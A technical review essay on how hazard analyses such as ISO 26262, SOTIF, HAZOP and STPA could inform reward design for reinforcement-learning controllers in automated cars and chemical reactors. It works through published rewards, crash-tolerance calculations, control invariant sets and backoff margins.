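ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the standard's *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA), in which engineers pair each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the resulting event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 (the situation almost never occurs) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability reflects how well an average driver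 could avoid the harm, with C3 meaning the harm is hardest to avoid.

The three ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D. A shortcut is to add the digits. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and the maximum of 10 gives D. The ASIL sets how rigorously engineers have to develop and test the system, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains.

An ASIL would make a poor penalty weight because it can give different risks the same rating. The ratings for a rare event with fatal injuries (S3, E2, C3) and a frequent one with minor injuries (S1, E4, C3) both add up to 8, so both events get ASIL B. The risk priority number has the same flaw.

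A trained policy can also brake too late when every component is working. ISO 21448, the standard for the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers this case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains the standard's main terms. A *functional insufficiency* is a gap in the requirements or a limit on what the system can do, and a *triggering condition* is the circumstance in which that insufficiency produces hazardous behaviour. For example, a policy might brake late in the rain because nobody specified how it should drive on wet roads. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for rating the risk.

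ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them. Engineers have to evaluate the known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Reward designers can write a specific predicate only for a known hazard. A general collision penalty also covers unknown hazards, but only if the simulator generates them.

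### Late braking as a penalty

Suppose an automated car comes up behind a slower car on a motorway and brakes too late. The ratings below are illustrative, not taken from a published HARA.

| Rating | Late braking | Place in training |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3: a crash at motorway speed can kill | Size of the penalty |
| Exposure | E4: slower cars are common | How often the simulator puts a slower car ahead |
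| Controllability | C3: nobody in the car is watching the road | Whether the simulator includes people who could step in |

The ratings add up to 10, so the event gets ASIL D. If the simulator produces slower cars as often as real traffic does, it already accounts for exposure, so the penalty should leave exposure out, just as it should leave out the occurrence score from an FMEA. The simulator accounts for controllability only if it models the people who might prevent the crash, such as a supervising driver. Severity is the only rating that must go into the reward, but S3 is a rank and doesn't determine how many points to subtract.

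The simulator has to reproduce how often conditions occur together. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that ISO 21448 requires engineers to consider how a triggering condition and a driving scenario depend on each other. Suppose low sun dazzles the cameras for 5% of driving time, and the car meets queues for 10% of it. If the simulator draws the two independently, they coincide 0.5% of the time. If half of the low sun actually occurs during rush-hour queues, the real figure is 2.5%. Reichenbächer and colleagues are developing a way to estimate such joint distributions from the sensors of production cars.

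A common signal for late braking is *time to collision* (TTC), the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. Unlike most unsafe control actions about timing, this one needs no timer, because any delay shows up in the gap. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner give the general form of the penalty. One version uses the inverse of TTC:

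$$r_{\text{safety}} = \begin{cases} -\,w/\text{TTC} & \text{if } \text{TTC} < t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The designer must choose the threshold $t$. If the slower car holds its speed and the automated car can brake at $b$, the automated car must start braking before TTC falls below the closing speed divided by $2b$ to avoid a collision. For $b$ = 6 m/s², the lowest TTCs at which it can start braking are as follows.

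| Situation | Closing speed | Latest TTC for full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 108 km/h behind a car at 72 km/h | 10 m/s | 0.8 s |
| 108 km/h behind a car at 36 km/h | 20 m/s | 1.7 s |
| 130 km/h towards a stationary queue | 36 m/s | 3.0 s |

A threshold of 3 seconds leaves more than 2 seconds to spare in the first case and none in the last. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car approaching the queue would need 6 seconds. A threshold that varies with closing speed and road grip would reflect the hazard more accurately.

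TTC also does not measure severity. Two cars in a traffic jam, 2 metres apart and closing at 1 m/s, have a TTC of 2 seconds, but a collision would do little damage. Multiplying the penalty by the square of the closing speed would correct for this. A car that follows 2 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite TTC, so tailgating needs its own term.

### What published rewards contain

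Abouelazm and colleagues sorted the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term, which they found in a dozen publications, is a fixed collision penalty that is the same for a scraped bumper as for a pedestrian hit at speed. Some designers vary the penalty with the type of road user or the speed of impact, and others add terms for near misses, distance or time to collision. Most of the publications add the terms together without weights. Others use weights, usually tuned by hand.

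The review does not trace any of these safety terms to a hazard analysis. Abouelazm and colleagues say that neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF offers a definition of safety that a reward designer could use. They are right that the standards contain no such formula, but a HARA produces a safety goal for each serious event, such as "the car must brake in time for slower traffic". Designers could start from these goals, as in the example above.

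A hazard analysis might also reveal conflicts between reward terms. The reward functions in two of the reviewed publications penalise hard braking for comfort, although it may be the only way to avoid a crash.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications and examines ten of them in detail, mostly through correspondence with the researchers. Eight research teams explained how they chose their rewards, and all eight had tuned them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. This is fairly direct evidence that the weights didn't come from hazard ratings. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so a safety engineer could not have audited the other nine from the published text.

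Thirteen of the 19 rewards also included hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. Such a penalty can discourage a car from steering around a hazard. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the papers with such hints in detail. None of the eight separated the hints from the true objective or discussed whether they changed the best policy. Potential-based shaping would have guaranteed that the hints left the best policy unchanged.

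### The crash-tolerance test

Knox and colleagues also devised a test that needs no training. It compares three trips: one that reaches its destination, one in which the car stays parked, and one that goes well until a crash halfway. Any sensible reward should rank them in that order, from best to worst. If it does, there is some success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked earn the same expected return $G$:

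$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

At any higher success rate, the reward favours driving. The test converts $p$ into kilometres per crash so designers can compare it with the figure for human drivers.

One of the rewards is for crossing a road junction. The agent gains 1 point for getting across, loses 10 points for a collision, and loses 0.01 points for each 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres.

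| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 steps × −0.01, plus 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 steps × −0.01, minus 10 | −10.1 |
| Waits until time runs out | 100 steps × −0.01 | −1 |

A safe crossing earns 1.8 points more than waiting, and a crash earns 9.1 points less. Crossing and waiting therefore break even at 9.1 ÷ 1.8, or about five safe crossings per crash (a safe-crossing probability of $p$ = 0.835). At that rate, the car drives 0.11 km per collision, which is 5.6 crossings of 20 metres if the crash happens halfway across. An agent that crashes on one attempt in seven would still earn more on average by crossing than by waiting.

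Nine of the ten rewards allowed this kind of calculation, though one of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher return than staying parked, so they failed regardless of the crash rate. In the original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the agent earns 1 point per metre and loses 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway earns 501 points and a parked car earns 0.

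An agent trained on the CARLA reward still has a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the episode and the agent loses the 500 points it could have earned on the rest of the route. But this deterrent shrinks as the car nears its destination. Ten metres before the end, an agent that crashes loses only about 10 points of progress.

The two rewards that passed the first check still tolerated far more crashes than human drivers cause. The stricter one broke even at 1.02 km per collision. According to Knox and colleagues, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, which implies about 2,000 km per crash for the drunk driver. They assumed that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would travel about 75,000 km per crash.

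The junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points, instead of 10, to match even the drunk teenage driver. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because crashes cluster at junctions and the human figures are averages over all driving. But even if junctions were 100 times as dangerous per kilometre as the average road, the penalty would still need to be about 1,800 points.

The stricter reward subtracts $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$ points for a collision at speed $v$, so it takes some account of severity. Knox and colleagues assumed a crash at the agent's average speed of 1.35 m/s, roughly walking pace. (The crash return printed in their appendix is too small, but their final result matches the formula.) At 10 m/s, with everything else unchanged, the break-even point rises from 1 km to about 45 km per collision. This is a large improvement but still far below the teenager's distance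 per collision.

A huge penalty could teach an unskilled agent never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to full size as the agent improves. They also suggest measuring the whole reward in money, which would help designers decide how large an S3 penalty should be. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A designer could weigh that against the value of passengers' time and let the simulator determine how often fatal crashes occur, much like the expected-cost version of an FMEA.

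### Newer rewards based on risk

Two recent designs replace the simple collision penalty with an estimate of risk. In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), Hu, Hu and colleagues present a method called GTR2L. It trains several models to predict what will happen next, including how other drivers will respond to one another. The risk of an action combines the predicted cost $\hat c$ with the uncertainty of the prediction $\hat\sigma$, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

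$$f = 0.9\,\hat c + 0.1\,\hat\sigma$$

The uncertainty rises when nearby cars travel at very different speeds. When its predictions are uncertain, the program also treats other cars as closer than they are. A Lagrangian method limits the average risk to 0.5.

The cost is 1 for a collision and 1 for running a red light. Hu and colleagues cite no hazard analysis for either, so the risk term is a general measure of danger. The cost limit doesn't seem to come from a hazard analysis either. They interpret the predicted cost as the probability of a violation, so the limit allows an average probability of around 50%. A reasonably competent agent would stay far below that, so the multiplier would fall towards zero. If so, most of the safety must come from other parts of the method, such as a large penalty based on the same reasoning as the bound from Thomas and colleagues.

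The table shows the share of test episodes with a collision in two simulated settings. SAC is a standard learning algorithm, SMBPO is the method that Thomas and colleagues used to test their bound, and FNI-RL is an earlier method for safe driving.

| Method | Two junctions with traffic lights, dense traffic | Long mixed route |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver | 3% | 32% |
| SAC | 26% | 24% |
| SAC with a Lagrangian limit | 21% | 17% |
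| SMBPO | 16% | 19% |
| FNI-RL | 9% | 12% |
| GTR2L | 3% | 5% |

The paper's text gives GTR2L collision rates of about 1% or less, but only the table's figures fit GTR2L's success rates. GTR2L had by far the fewest collisions of the learned methods, although a simple rule-based driver did equally well at the two junctions. A commuter with GTR2L's collision rate on the long route would crash about once a fortnight, though the simulated traffic may be harder than a normal commute.

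Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The collision rate late in training rose from 6% to about 11% when they removed the predictions of how drivers respond to one another. They didn't remove the risk limit, so its contribution is unknown.

The ordinary part of the reward would fail the first check from Knox and colleagues, because it scores crashing halfway higher than staying parked. At 10 m/s on the long route, the agent earns more than 1 point per step, and a collision subtracts only 1 point. The method relies on its additional penalty to make the crash score lower than staying parked.

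Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, instead surrounds the car with a *risk field*, which gives every nearby position a danger value. The field combines obstacles, lane position, road edges and comfort, and the reward subtracts the risk around the car or along its planned path. The part for another vehicle at distance $d$ is

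$$\mathcal{R}_o = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_d^2}\right)\left(1 + \lambda_v\,\Delta v\right)$$

where $\Delta v$ is the relative speed, $\sigma_d$ sets how far the field reaches and $\lambda_v$ sets how much speed matters. This penalises the agent before a collision, but it fits late braking poorly. A higher closing speed makes the field stronger without making it reach further. Suppose $\sigma_d$ is 10 metres and $\lambda_v$ is 0.1. A car closing at 30 m/s needs 75 metres to brake at 6 m/s², yet at 50 metres the risk is only about 0.00001. By the time the penalty becomes noticeable, braking can't prevent the crash. A larger $\sigma_d$ would solve this but would also penalise ordinary driving in slow traffic.

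Liu says designers should calibrate the weights from traffic rules, vehicle limits and accident statistics, but gives no values and describes no hazard analysis behind the terms. The field is therefore also a general measure of danger. It counts some dangers twice, because the reward penalises distance from the lane centre both in the field and in a separate term.

The simulator also repeats scenarios with a high risk estimate, such as a sudden cut-in or a slippery road, more often in testing and training. As with injected faults, the designer would need to correct for the changed scenario frequencies before comparing the reward with real crash rates.

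Liu reports that the full system earned more reward and completed routes more reliably than the alternatives, but presents the results as curves without numerical values. Liu lists collision rate as a measure but plots only reward, success, route completion, speed and smoothness, so the plots give little basis for judging whether the risk field prevented crashes.

### Hazard analyses of driving systems

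No published study of road driving appears to use an STPA or an ISO 26262 analysis in training and then measure the resulting policy. The closest work is by Imrie and colleagues, who started from a HAZOP for a delivery vehicle, and Senczyszyn and colleagues, who started from an STPA for a drone, but neither system drives on a road.

Engineers have analysed the hazards of driving systems. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies ISO 21448 to a planner that calculates its path from a mathematical model, so there is no learned policy to retrain. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues applied STPA to a motorway pilot and found 13 hazards. One of their unsafe control actions is steering or speed control that comes "too early or too late" in an unplanned situation.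 This includes late braking, but "unplanned situation" is too vague for a predicate, so a designer would have to replace it with something like the TTC thresholds above. They also treat never starting a trip as one of the system's options, which is the choice the crash-tolerance test examines.

In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) came closer to training by extending STPA to the whole development of a motorway driving system based on neural networks, including data collection and training. They looked for unsafe control actions at each stage, such as developers leaving situations out of the simulated scenes, and traced some hazards to the training objectives. They used the results to design a safety monitor and a set of responses for the car on the road.

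Their six hazards can also serve as a checklist for the reward terms that Abouelazm and Knox and their colleagues describe.

| Hazard | Closest published reward term |
|---|---|
| Wrong lane position | Penalty for leaving the lane or its centre |
| Unsafe distance to other road users | Penalty on distance or TTC |
| Unreasonable path | Penalties on steering and jerky movement, in part |
| Wrong response to traffic signals | Penalty for running a red light |
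| Driving outside the conditions the system was designed for | None |
| Failure to hand over control safely when the system degrades | None |

Fixing the last two would take more than a new penalty. The driving agents in these studies choose steering, speed or lane changes, so they have no way to hand control to a person. A designer would first have to add an action such as "ask the driver to take over" and a simulated driver who sometimes takes several seconds to respond.

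## How are process hazards built into learned controllers?

Chemical plants should be an easier case than cars, because many already have a hazard analysis. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) traces HAZOP to Imperial Chemical Industries in the 1960s. Laws in the United States and Europe now require operators of high-hazard plants to analyse their hazards, and many use HAZOP. Researchers training a reactor controller could therefore start from an existing list of deviations, causes and safeguards, but they have mostly started from limits they assumed.

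### From "more temperature" to a limit

Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, simulate a 100-litre stirred tank. Reactant flows in, the mixture flows out, and a jacket of coolant removes the heat of the reaction. With the coolant at 300 K (27 °C), the simulated tank is in equilibrium at 350 K with half the reactant used up. This equilibrium is delicate because a warmer mixture reacts faster and gives off more heat. If the cooling can't keep up, the result is *thermal runaway*.

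A HAZOP row for this tank might look like this (the entries are illustrative).

| HAZOP column | Entry | Place in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | More temperature in the reactor | The signal to monitor, $T$ |
| Cause | Coolant valve sticks shut | Fault that the simulator injects |
| Consequence | Thermal runaway; the vessel may burst | Size of the penalty |
| Safeguard | High-temperature interlock stops the feed | Rule in the simulator |

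"More" isn't a number, so somebody has to choose one. Bo and colleagues require the temperature to stay between 345 and 355 K. With 355 K as the upper limit, the row becomes either a penalty that grows with the violation or a cost signal:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - w\cdot\max(0,\,T-355) \qquad\text{or}\qquad c = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } T>355\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A penalty can also be set for the wrong direction of deviation. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes a 1,000-point penalty for thermal runaway in a polymerisation reactor, but according to the text it applies when the temperature drops below −50 °C. This may be a slip in the write-up. Checking the penalty against a hazard analysis row for "more temperature" would have caught the mismatch.

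Penalty limits could also come from a plant's interlocks, which are automatic devices that override the controller when a variable passes a set value. In the simulated plant of *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), the interlocks halt everything if the reactor reaches 175 °C, so a penalty that started at 180 °C would never apply. *OperAItor* (2026) simulates eleven interlocks, most of which stop the feed along with other flows. But its designers defined these responses for the benchmark "rather than obtained from a formal hazard and operability study", so limits taken from them would be no better supported than assumed ones.

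The temperature limit also leaves out the cause of the overheating. Suppose the tank is at 350 K and the coolant valve sticks shut, so the jacket stops removing heat. In Bo and colleagues' equations, the temperature then rises at more than 100 K per minute and passes 355 K in less than three seconds. Their agent acts only every six seconds, and it observes only the temperature and the reactant concentration, neither of which changes at the moment the valve fails. The penalty on temperature therefore applies before the agent has had a chance to respond.

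The safeguard in the row wouldn't be enough either. If the interlock stops the feed but the coolant is still off, the reactant already in the tank can heat the mixture by about another 105 K. The plant would also need emergency cooling or a way to dump the tank's contents. Simulating the valve failure would reveal this, but a reward containing only the 355 K limit would not.

STPA would describe the same danger differently. In slides on a chemical reactor, Thomas lists two hazards: release of a toxic chemical and inability to produce the product. The second is analogous to a platform door that stays shut. For the stirred tank, an unsafe control action might be "the controller keeps feeding reactant while no coolant is flowing". Checking for this requires a coolant flow sensor, but the predicate becomes true as soon as the flow stops, before the temperature rises.

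### A HAZOP inside a predictive controller

*Model predictive control* (MPC) chooses actions using a model of the process rather than learning by trial and error. At each step, it predicts the results of possible control actions, picks the best sequence that satisfies its constraints, and carries out only the first action before recalculating. The constraints are written as inequalities, so an engineer can check them.

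Marques and Alvarez (2023), in *Model Predictive Control with Safety Constraint Embedded in Hazard and Operability Study*, applied a HAZOP to a simulated 3,000-litre reactor that makes polystyrene. They examined three deviations: a hotter feed, a higher concentration of initiator (the chemical that starts the reaction), and hotter coolant. All three raise the reactor temperature and could lead to a runaway. They turned the results into a single safety index:

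$$S = 200\left(\frac{T}{323.5}\right)^2 + 100\left(\frac{T_C}{305.2}\right)^2 + 25\left(\frac{\eta}{3.89}\right)^2 \le 320$$

Here $T$ is the reactor temperature, $T_C$ is the temperature of the fluid in the cooling jacket and $\eta$ is the viscosity of the product. The denominators are the values in normal steady operation.

The variables come from the HAZOP, but Marques and Alvarez write that they added the weights and the threshold "empirically". In normal steady operation, which is the reference state, each fraction equals 1, so the index is 200 + 100 + 25 = 325. This is above the limit of 320, so normal operation violates the constraint.

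The viscosity term also contradicts the HAZOP. According to the table, viscosity falls as the reactor approaches a runaway, but in the index a lower viscosity reduces $S$, which allows a higher temperature. A fall in viscosity from 3.89 to 3.5, the controller's lowest target, offsets a temperature rise of almost 4 K. A penalty on low viscosity, or no viscosity term, would fit the analysis better.

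In the tests, a feed that was 4 K too hot raised the reactor to about 331.5 K without a controller and 321 K with one. With coolant 6 K too hot, the temperatures were about 331 K and 323.5 K. Marques and Alvarez conclude that the safety constraint prevents thermal runaway, but they didn't test the controller without the constraint, and any competent controller would do better than none. The constraint is also in a slower layer that sets economic targets, for instance once an hour, rather than in the predictive controller, which runs every few minutes and reacts to sudden changes.

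The HAZOP table deliberately omits causes. The controller adjusts the flows of initiator and coolant, and a stuck coolant valve would leave it able to adjust only the initiator. None of the three tests covers that case.

Still, a reader can find the problem with the threshold by adding three numbers. If the same index had been used as a penalty when training a neural network, the agent might have learned to run the reactor a little cold, and a reader would have no equally simple way to see why from the trained network.

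### Staying where recovery is possible

A learned controller must account for whether the reactor can stay within its limits, as well as whether it is within them now. At 354 K, the stirred tank is below its limit of 355 K. If half the reactant remains, the coldest available coolant lowers the temperature by about 10 K per minute. If 90% remains, the temperature still rises by about 100 K per minute at full cooling, so the controller can no longer keep the tank below its limit, just as the car that is too close to a pedestrian can no longer stop in time.

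Bo and colleagues exclude such states with a *control invariant set*, a set of states from which some action always keeps the system inside the set:

$$x \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an allowed action } u \text{ with } f(x,u) \in R$$

where $f$ gives the next state. They calculated the largest such set for the tank before training began. It covers the whole temperature range but only part of the range of concentrations.

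Training uses the set in three ways. The agent earns 10,000 points for each step that ends inside the set and loses 1,000 for each that ends outside. Every episode starts inside the set, so the agent doesn't waste time on states from which no policy could recover. If an action takes the reactor outside the set, the simulator returns it to its previous state so the agent can try again.

They trained 20 agents for 10,000 episodes each and tested them on 10,000 episodes of 200 steps. An episode counted as a failure if the reactor left the set. They compared these agents with others whose reward, starting states and resets used only the ordinary limits.

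| Training episodes | Failures with the set | Failures with ordinary limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.42% | 34.30% |
| 30,000 | 6.55% | 19.83% |
| 50,000 | 4.84% | 14.58% |

Agents with the set did better after 10,000 episodes than agents without it did after 50,000. But the experiment changed the reward, the starting states and the resets together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Failure rates also varied widely between training runs, from 0.02% to 13.90% after the same amount of training.

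The reward may explain why failures remained so common. A perfect episode earns 2 million points, and leaving the set once reduces this by only 11,000, or about half a percent, because the simulator then puts the reactor back. The reset gives the agent more practice near the boundary, but it also keeps the penalty small for a mistake that, in a real plant, would lead to a violation whatever the controller did next.

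Bo and colleagues added a supervisor for use after training that predicts the result of each action before the reactor carries it out. If the action would take the reactor outside the set, the agent receives the penalty and trains further on that state. If the agent still can't find a safe action, the supervisor takes one from a backup table. With the supervisor, the reactor stayed inside the set in all 10,000 episodes. After the extra training, one agent's failure rate without the supervisor fell from 7.91% to 0.02%.

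The supervisor needs an accurate model. When the feed's temperature and concentration varied at random, a version that ignored these disturbances failed in 28 of 10,000 episodes, while one that used a smaller set and checked the worst possible disturbance had no failures.

None of this protects against the stuck valve. Bo and colleagues assumed the limits of 345 and 355 K instead of deriving them from a hazard analysis. Their guarantee also relies on the assumption that the controller can always set the coolant anywhere between 285 and 315 K, but the HAZOP row describes a loss of that cooling. Profit makes this conflict worse, because the most profitable steady state they calculated was at 354.98 K, only 0.02 K below the upper limit. Their trained agents settled well away from that limit, but no rule required them to.

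### Tightening a limit until it holds

A controller that aims for exactly 420 K will often overshoot when the chemistry varies from batch to batch. The simple remedy is to aim lower. In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) automated the choice of how much lower to aim.

Their agent learns two things about each action: the product it will lead to, $Q$, and the worst violation it will lead to before the batch ends, $G$. A negative $G$ means that the process stays within the limit. The agent then picks

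$$\max_u\; Q(x,u) \quad\text{subject to}\quad G(x,u) + b \le 0$$

where $b$ is a safety margin called a *backoff*. After training, the program simulates many batches and adjusts $b$ until the share without a violation reaches a chosen level, such as 90%. A CMDP would limit the average violation, whereas this method limits the probability that any violation occurs during a batch.

Pan and colleagues present two case studies. The first is a reactor that runs in four-hour batches, where the temperature must stay below 420 K and the volume below 800 litres. The second is a culture of cyanobacteria that produces a blue pigment, with limits on nitrate and on the ratio of pigment to biomass. They chose a target of at most 10% violations for the reactor and 1% for the culture. The table includes a model predictive controller (MPC) for comparison.

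| Controller | Reactor: batches with a violation | Reactor: product | Culture: batches with a violation | Culture: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no backoff | 44% | 680 | 82% | 0.169 |
| Learned, with backoff | 9% | 532 | 1% | 0.166 |
| MPC | 66% | 714 | 53% | 0.168 |

The margin barely reduced output for the culture, but it cut the reactor's output by 22% and still left violations in 9% of batches. A plant that ran such batches around the clock would break a limit about every other day. The method met its target, but safety engineers would not accept that target for a runaway reaction.

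The comparison with MPC favored the learned controller. The MPC controller used fixed, average values for the chemistry and had no safety margin, so frequent violations were to be expected. Engineers can add backoffs to MPC too, and a fairer test would include them in both controllers.

Pan and colleagues say they set the 420 K limit "due to safety reasons" but cite no hazard analysis for it. The probability also leaves out information that a HAZOP would include. A batch that reaches 421 K counts the same as one that reaches 500 K. The limit applies only at the controller's decision points, which are 24 minutes apart, so a short excursion between them might not count. The simulated batches vary in their chemistry, but the cooling always works, so the 9% violation rate assumes that no equipment fails.

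### What plants use

Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, group the work on safe learned controllers into backoffs, control invariant sets and *control barrier functions*. A barrier function limits how fast the process may approach a boundary. With $h = 355 - T$, for example, the rule could be

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

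If $\alpha$ is 2 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 10 K per minute at 350 K and 2 K per minute at 354 K. The designer still has to supply the 355 K limit. Devarakonda and colleagues call the formal link between process safety and safe reinforcement learning a "key yet untapped research question", which is consistent with the studies above.

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) argues that chemical processes usually need limits that hold at every step, during training and afterwards. It also finds a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry. For well-understood processes, it recommends that the agent choose targets for conventional controllers, which then keep the process stable. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable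 Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) takes a similar approach, using reinforcement learning to tune an existing operating recipe, which engineers can still read.

There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses a HAZOP or an STPA to train a process controller. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* covers a steel-casting line in Algeria, but the line's controller is conventionally programmed. Leonida (2025) reports in *AI-Powered Safety* that a method patented by Schneider Electric does the reverse, using reinforcement learning to help find hazards. The closest recent work may be on agents that recognise the onset of a runaway. Kummer presents such agents in *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*, asks how heavily to penalise unsafe behaviour, and lists a laboratory pilot plant as future work.

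At least one plant uses a learned controller. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials would adopt its reinforcement learning system for a distillation column in Japan, after a field test of almost a year. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, reports that the system has run for more than four years. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable and recover waste heat. The agent took over and cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control.

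ENEOS trained the agent in a simulator, then had operators review its suggestions and enter the accepted ones by hand for six months before it controlled the valves directly. Fixed rules limit what the agent can do, the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch it off. Safety therefore doesn't depend on the reward, because the plant still has the kinds of safeguards that a HAZOP lists, and they work whatever the agent does.

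An operator without four years of experience needs another way to decide whether to switch an agent on. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests trained agents under simulated stress, then approves them, rejects them or falls back on conventional control. In tests on a papermaking process and a standard chemical plant simulation, 4.4% of the agents it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative.

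These figures depend on what "unsafe" means. Jang and colleagues combine violations, tail risk and recovery time into one score, and an agent can lose 0.2 from it before failing. A violation rate of 10% directly removes only 0.05. The figures also depend on which stresses the simulator includes, which are noisy sensors, delays and drift for papermaking, and 21 standard disturbances, noise and sticking valves for the chemical plant. An operator could instead take the stresses from the causes listed in the plant's own HAZOP, including the coolant valve that sticks shut, and test the agent against each one.

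## What is lost between the analysis and the reward?

The plant's HAZOP lists the stuck coolant valve, but a reward that only penalises temperatures above 355 K leaves it out. Designers can recover some of the lost information by adding a timer for a deadline, correcting a distorted severity score, or limiting the worst cases instead of the average. They can't recover the rest by changing the weights or the algorithm.

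### Why the action was unsafe

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) separates loss scenarios in which the controller issues an unsafe action from those in which the process doesn't carry out a safe action. A penalty depends only on what happened. For the lift door, if the simulator knows where the passenger is, the designer can penalise either the Close command or the contact itself.

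| What happened | Penalty on the command | Penalty on contact | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy closes the door early to save time | Yes | Yes | Retrain the policy |
| A dirty light curtain reports a clear doorway | Yes | Yes | Clean or duplicate the sensor |
| The policy sends Open, but the motor jams | No | Yes | Repair the motor |

The first two cases produce the same penalties, although retraining can properly fix only the first. In the jammed-motor case, a penalty on the command does not account for the injury, and a penalty on contact punishes the agent for acting correctly.

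STPA also covers causes outside the machine. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) lists human decisions, organisational factors and conflicts between controllers alongside component failures and software bugs. If the building's owner has cut the cleaning budget, a heavier penalty on the door will not keep the light curtain clean.

Designers can keep some causes by injecting them as faults in the simulator, but a reviewer then has to read the simulator's settings as well as the reward. DeepSTPA, from Qi and colleagues, traces a failure back into development. For the learned emergency brake, the possible causes include wrong training settings and an image-processing layer too coarse to extract enough information from a real scene.

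Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA's coverage of causes as comprehensive and ordinary STPA's as partial, though DeepSTPA is their own method. They also rate DeepSTPA's cost and complexity as high. Some of the remedies DeepSTPA produced are general training advice, such as replaying past experience, which their description of the brake's training already includes.

### Contexts that nobody measures

If the simulator contains a context that the agent can't observe, the penalty still applies, but the agent can't tell when. *The One RING* (2024) describes an indoor navigation policy that learned to drive robots of many sizes without receiving their dimensions. A wide robot can collide in a gap that is safe for a narrow one. The policy learned to take cautious paths, and a collision penalty of 0.1 cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03%. The share of collision-free episodes rose from 46.9% to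 60.6%.

The agent becomes more careful everywhere, as with the light curtain that has no self-test signal. A narrow robot presumably takes detours that only a wide one needs. Giving the policy the robot's width as an input would address the cause.

A context missing from the simulator is a worse problem, because the predicate never becomes true. For example, a dog's lead can be too thin for a light curtain to detect. If the door closes on the lead and the car moves off, the dog may be badly hurt. An analyst can quickly add this case to the list of unsafe control actions, but a simulator that models passengers as plain cylinders will never produce it. Senczyszyn and colleagues likewise acknowledge that real flights of their drone may reveal loss scenarios their simulator can't reproduce.

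When nobody can measure or simulate a context, the hazard needs a different kind of control, such as a new sensor, a restriction on where the system operates, or a warning sign by the lift. The entry in the analysis should stay open until one of these exists, and should not be deleted just because it has no reward term.

### Hazards with several controllers

An STPA control structure usually contains several controllers, some of them people, but the reward goes to one agent. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) is about cooperative driving, where two automated cars might both move into the same gap because it was empty when each one checked.

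It isn't obvious how to divide the penalty for that crash. If each car's agent receives all of it, both may learn to give way and wait for the other, but if each receives half, both may learn to risk taking the gap. A person can't receive a share. *From Silos to Systems* describes how a false alarm from a hospital's early-warning system could mislead a physician. A designer can penalise the system for false alarms, but a large penalty would train it not to raise alarms, and part of the problem may be how the hospital taught its physicians to use them.

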